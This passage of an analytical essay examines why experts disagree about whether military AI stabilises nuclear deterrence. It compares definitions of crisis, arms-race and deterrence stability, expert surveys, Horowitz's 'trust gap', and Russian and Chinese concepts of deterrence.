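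Zatsepina, like Su and colleagues, also leaves out Acton's requirement that the motive be fear of an opponent's first strike. Zatsepina cites the view that Moscow sees limited nuclear first use as a way to coerce NATO. A strike for that purpose would be a failure of strategic stability under Zatsepina's definition, but not under Acton's.

### Opposed claims restated

Some experts seem to disagree only because they mean different kinds of stability. Sethi concludes that AI leaves the foundation of deterrence intact, because no attacker can rule out retaliation. Su and colleagues warn that a technological gap could make a state with a small arsenal doubt that its forces would survive, and tempt it to strike first. Sethi's claim is about deterrence stability, and theirs is about crisis stability. Both can be true. In the worked model, for example, A's strike threshold had halved, but retaliation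 could still ruin A.

Sethi also accepts the warning, and expects threatened states to keep their weapons on high alert. Sethi's reassurance applies to states with "reasonably secure" forces, so the remaining question is a narrower, factual one about which states have them. Russia clearly does, but North Korea may not.

AI Frontiers argues that AI will not start a nuclear war soon, because it expects governments not to hand launch decisions to machines. It also argues that AI makes people more likely to start one, through arms racing and miscalculation. The two claims are compatible because they concern different risks. The article raises many of the concerns behind the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, though someone who read only the headline might think it dismissed them.

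The dispute over decision time is harder to explain by different meanings of stability, because both sides are talking about crisis stability. Horowitz presents the case that AI in early warning could give leaders more time, while Zatsepina expects AI to leave them less. Specifying how AI is used explains a little of the disagreement, since Zatsepina is concerned not only with launch detection but also with decision support and faster conflicts. Sethi makes both points about decision time almost side by side.

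If better software detected an attack two minutes sooner, a president might use the time to ask more questions, or planners might shorten the whole procedure so that missiles could launch earlier. Su and colleagues think states may adopt more AI to respond at machine speed, which suggests the second outcome is at least possible. Which outcome occurs depends on how military organisations behave, so agreeing on a definition of stability would not settle the question.

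Zatsepina also draws the general conclusion that more AI does not bring more stability under current conditions, arguing that the stabilizing uses all need transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. This is a good objection to using AI for treaty verification or communication between rivals. It is a much weaker objection to using AI for early warning, because a country can improve its own radar software without anyone else's trust.

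### What the surveys asked

Surveys could show whether experts who distinguish between the kinds of stability judge each one differently. In *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), Onderco and Zutt reported on a survey of 85 experts and interviews with 14 decision-makers. They concluded that emerging technologies destabilize nuclear deterrence by increasing nuclear risk.

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* summarizes a talk the researchers gave there in October 2020. It reports that the vast majority of experts called cyber weapons, AI and hypersonic weapons all destabilizing, and ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive. It gives the number of experts as 427, which may be how many the researchers invited. The summary describes the subject as "strategic and crisis stability" and gives no separate result for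 arms racing, so an expert worried about an arms build-up and one worried about a first strike would both appear under "destabilizing".

Other studies divide the subject differently. Favaro's *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability* (2021) describes *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (2021), a King's College London report, as a study of crisis stability. That report notes wide agreement that emerging technologies increase the risk of nuclear use. *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, groups its survey findings by what a technology does, with separate chapters for surprise first strikes and for interference with command and control.

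Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) give the clearest breakdown in *Negative Multiplicity*. In autumn 2021, they asked 30 experts to score, from 0 to 5, the likely effects of 12 technologies up to 2040. For each technology, the survey had 11 scored questions on arms-race stability, 10 on crisis stability and 18 on humanitarian principles, such as sparing civilians. The stability questions covered only US relations with Russia and China. Most treated good and bad effects separately, so a technology could score highly on both.

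| Technology | Arms-race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for command, intelligence and surveillance | Strengthens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Quantum technology for command, intelligence and surveillance | Weakens | Strengthens | Strengthens |
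| Quantum code-breaking and encryption, physical and cognitive enhancement of soldiers, synthetic biology | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |

The experts thought five of the 12 technologies would affect arms-race stability and crisis stability in opposite directions. None of the five is a use of AI, but the survey does not show that the distinction between the two kinds of stability matters little for AI.

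The verdicts don't show how large each effect was. Experts rated AI for information warfare among the worst technologies for crisis stability, because false information could divide a leader's advisers and turn the public towards hasty action. In their ratings, AI for cyber operations and for weapons did more of its harm through arms racing. The verdict on AI for surveillance was only narrowly favourable, because its good and bad effects nearly cancelled out.

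The choice of questions also matters. None of the 11 questions on arms-race stability was about whether a state would enlarge its nuclear force. They covered military advantage, American spending priorities, regional stability, treaties and verification, so a technology that led Washington to buy more drones could score badly. Only one of the 10 questions on crisis stability concerned a disarming first strike, while four concerned the quality of information and awareness of the situation. A system that showed one state where its rival's launchers were could do well on those four and badly on the first-strike question.

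All the experts lived in Western Europe or North America, and Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that many of the effects the group called positive worked by strengthening the United States and its allies against their rivals. The Tsinghua researchers who described Chinese and Russian fears of tracking were judging American surveillance from the other side. The two groups still disagree when they discuss the same AI use and the same kind of stability, because they differ over whose advantage makes the world safer. That disagreement is partly about facts and partly about loyalty.

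The answers are also old for a forecast about AI, since the experts gave them before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before language models came into wide use. Favaro and colleagues cite a review that found earlier military forecasts less accurate for information technology than for technologies with physical effects.

### Trust that changes with time

Horowitz thinks experts disagree partly because they are describing different periods. Pessimists about AI may be right about the early period of its use, and optimists about the later one. People are overconfident in a technology when it is new. Then comes what he calls a "trust gap", when the technology has improved but its users still doubt it. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance.

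One of Horowitz's examples of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were already reliable, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew, which probably made their army less effective. In a more recent survey, soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when both had identical capabilities. Horowitz admits that the pattern is not universal. Confidence in DVD players, for example, rose roughly in step with their quality.

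If he is right, the risk is greatest when AI progresses at a moderate speed, because armed forces are then enthusiastic enough to put software into service before researchers have made it reliable. Very slow progress would keep armed forces from adopting AI, and very fast progress might fix its faults early.

Operators may learn less from experience in nuclear warning than in most other work, because they will have no real attacks to learn from. Developers also replace AI models quickly, so a crew that has learned to judge one version might soon have to start again with another.

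Horowitz's explanation also fits AI used for warning better than AI used for tracking. An accurate, well-understood warning system makes a mistaken launch less likely, but a tracking system with the same qualities gives B more to fear, because A would have good reason to trust it. Horowitz recognises this, and says that slower progress would be better for stability where AI threatens second-strike forces. Over time, experts may therefore come to agree about warning while the problem of tracking gets worse.

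### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz still expects the states least sure of their ability to retaliate to take the greatest risks with automation. He thinks confidence in American forces may be one reason senior officials in Washington have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear systems. In 2016, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said the new B-21 would have a crew, explaining that he liked "the man in the loop".

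Russia is a difficult case for this argument. Its ability to retaliate is hardly in doubt, yet it has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional forces and might therefore rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it makes the prediction harder to test because confidence in retaliation is no longer the only factor.

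There is also some evidence against Horowitz's suggestion that automation might tempt Pakistan. Su and colleagues report that in 2024 Pakistan endorsed an international document calling for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. The document was not binding, though, so Pakistan gave up little by endorsing it.

China may be a better test. If its new silos make China more confident that it could retaliate, Horowitz's argument implies that it will take fewer risks with automation. The build-up would then have damaged arms-race stability but made an accidental launch less likely.

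### Different national ideas of deterrence

Zatsepina attributes Russia's approach more to its ideas than to its weakness. *Sderzhivanie*, the Russian word usually translated as "deterrence", is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". The English word mainly means threatening to respond, while the Russian one also covers acting early to stop an opponent, using anything from diplomacy and information campaigns to conventional missiles and nuclear weapons. Under its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia aims to keep an enemy uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, whereas Western governments have generally preferred clearer signals.

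Such misunderstandings also arise without AI. Some Western analysts believed Russia was exploiting a "yield gap", in which Washington would hesitate to answer a small nuclear strike because it had too few small weapons of its own. Kofman and Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, found no such reasoning in Russian strategy. Russian planners expected American restraint because the United States would have less at stake in a distant regional war.

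Zatsepina worries that AI systems' assessments would incorporate such misunderstandings. Suppose Russia disperses some launchers early in a dispute, hoping to make NATO hold back. A program built on the assumption that states disperse launchers only when they expect war might report that Russia was preparing to attack.

The argument rests on doctrine, speeches and other scholars' work, and Zatsepina makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear forces. The argument also doesn't show that software would misread Russia more often than people do. Human analysts believed in the yield gap, and a program trained on Russian military writing might correct them. Zatsepina cites a proposal by Holmes and Wheeler to use AI to help leaders understand an adversary's motives and limits. AI would make matters worse if leaders questioned it less than they question their own analysts, or if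 it left them less time to question what they were told.

Horowitz and Zatsepina mostly explain different things. Horowitz asks why scholars disagree about AI, while Zatsepina asks why governments using AI might misread each other. Their explanations compete more directly over Russia. It would support Horowitz if Russian interest in automated weapons faded once Moscow felt secure in its conventional forces, whereas Zatsepina's account would look stronger if that interest persisted.

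Translation also affects the word "stability." If deterrence includes acting early to hold an enemy back, a Russian strategist could see stable deterrence where Acton would see crisis instability. In a joint statement in June 2016, Putin and Xi called the traditional, purely military view of strategic stability too narrow. They added a political side, including obeying the UN Charter on the use of force and not interfering in other countries' affairs. A Russian or Chinese official who calls American policy destabilizing may therefore be complaining about sanctions or alliances as well as missiles.

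Chinese experts do not all use "strategic stability" this broadly. Su and colleagues summarise these experts' worries about AI as including weaker deterrence, escalation, arms racing and challenges to strategic stability. As Acton uses the term, that list includes some dangers twice. But the list combines the views of several writers and may not reflect how any one of them defines the term.

Su and colleagues report that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software and applications in command systems, while the American meaning is much broader. If both governments promised to keep AI out of NC3, they might be promising different things.

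### Doubts about the yardstick

Some writers doubt that stability is the right standard. Colby worries that it could make conventional war look safer, and the Berlin dispute that Gavin recounts shows how little one can learn from a ratio of first-strike costs about events after the first nuclear explosion.

Favaro and colleagues raise a different problem, that research on stability often ignores civilians. In their survey, AI for command and surveillance strengthened both kinds of stability but weakened humanitarian principles. AI could also protect civilians while weakening stability. If it helped armies fight with fewer civilian deaths, governments might go to war more readily, and some of those wars could become nuclear crises.

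Acton replies to critics of strategic stability that the concept is narrow and that nobody should expect it to explain all wars. This defence is fair, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from the concept. An AI system could leave crisis, arms-race and deterrence stability intact and still be a bad idea because it made conventional aggression easier or killed more civilians.

### Whether one verdict is possible

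A government deciding whether to buy a system needs some way to combine the system's different effects into one judgement. Favaro and colleagues label a technology "mixed" when its effects on their three standards differ. The label is accurate, but it gives a defence minister little help in deciding whether to buy.

An alternative is to estimate how many people each choice would kill. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year and that a war would kill 50 million people, which gives an average of 250,000 deaths a year. An AI system cuts the chance of deliberate war to 0.4 percent but adds a 0.05 percent chance of accidental war. It also prompts an arms build-up that raises the death toll of any war to 60 million. The total chance of war falls to 0.45 percent a year, but average deaths rise to 270,000 a year.

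Someone who mainly wants to prevent any nuclear war would accept this system, and someone who wants to minimise expected deaths would reject it, even if they agreed on every number and definition. In practice they would also disagree on the numbers, because nobody can measure a change of a twentieth of a percentage point in the chance of nuclear war. A single verdict is possible in principle, but it would depend on guesses and a choice of values, which the word "destabilizing" tends to hide.

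It is more useful to keep the effects separate until the decision has to be made. In a 2024 article that Zatsepina discusses, Zala separates two risks of AI in decision-making. One is that humans lose oversight of nuclear and powerful conventional weapons, and the other is that people still decide but rely on information from a machine. Promises of human control mainly address the loss of oversight.

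A claim about AI and stability should specify how the AI is used, who has it, the kind of stability, the period, and whether the effect depends on what the system can do or on what others believe about it. A's defence minister called the tracking system stabilizing, but a fuller claim would be, "For the next ten years, our tracking of B's mobile missiles will make B less willing to start a war, provided B believes the system works."

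The fuller claim is easier to challenge. B's chief of staff could accept it but point out that the same belief would make B more likely to fire early if war came anyway. B's treasury could dispute the ten-year period, because new submarines might be at sea before it ends.

Published warnings often include only some of these details. According to Su and colleagues, a committee of Britain's House of Lords acknowledged in a 2023 report that AI might threaten second-strike forces and make a nuclear-armed adversary more likely to strike first in a crisis. This warning covers deterrence stability and crisis stability, and it identifies whose first strike is the concern. But it doesn't specify whether the danger comes from AI that can actually find submarines, which may be decades away, or from an adversary's belief that AI can find them, which could arise much sooner.
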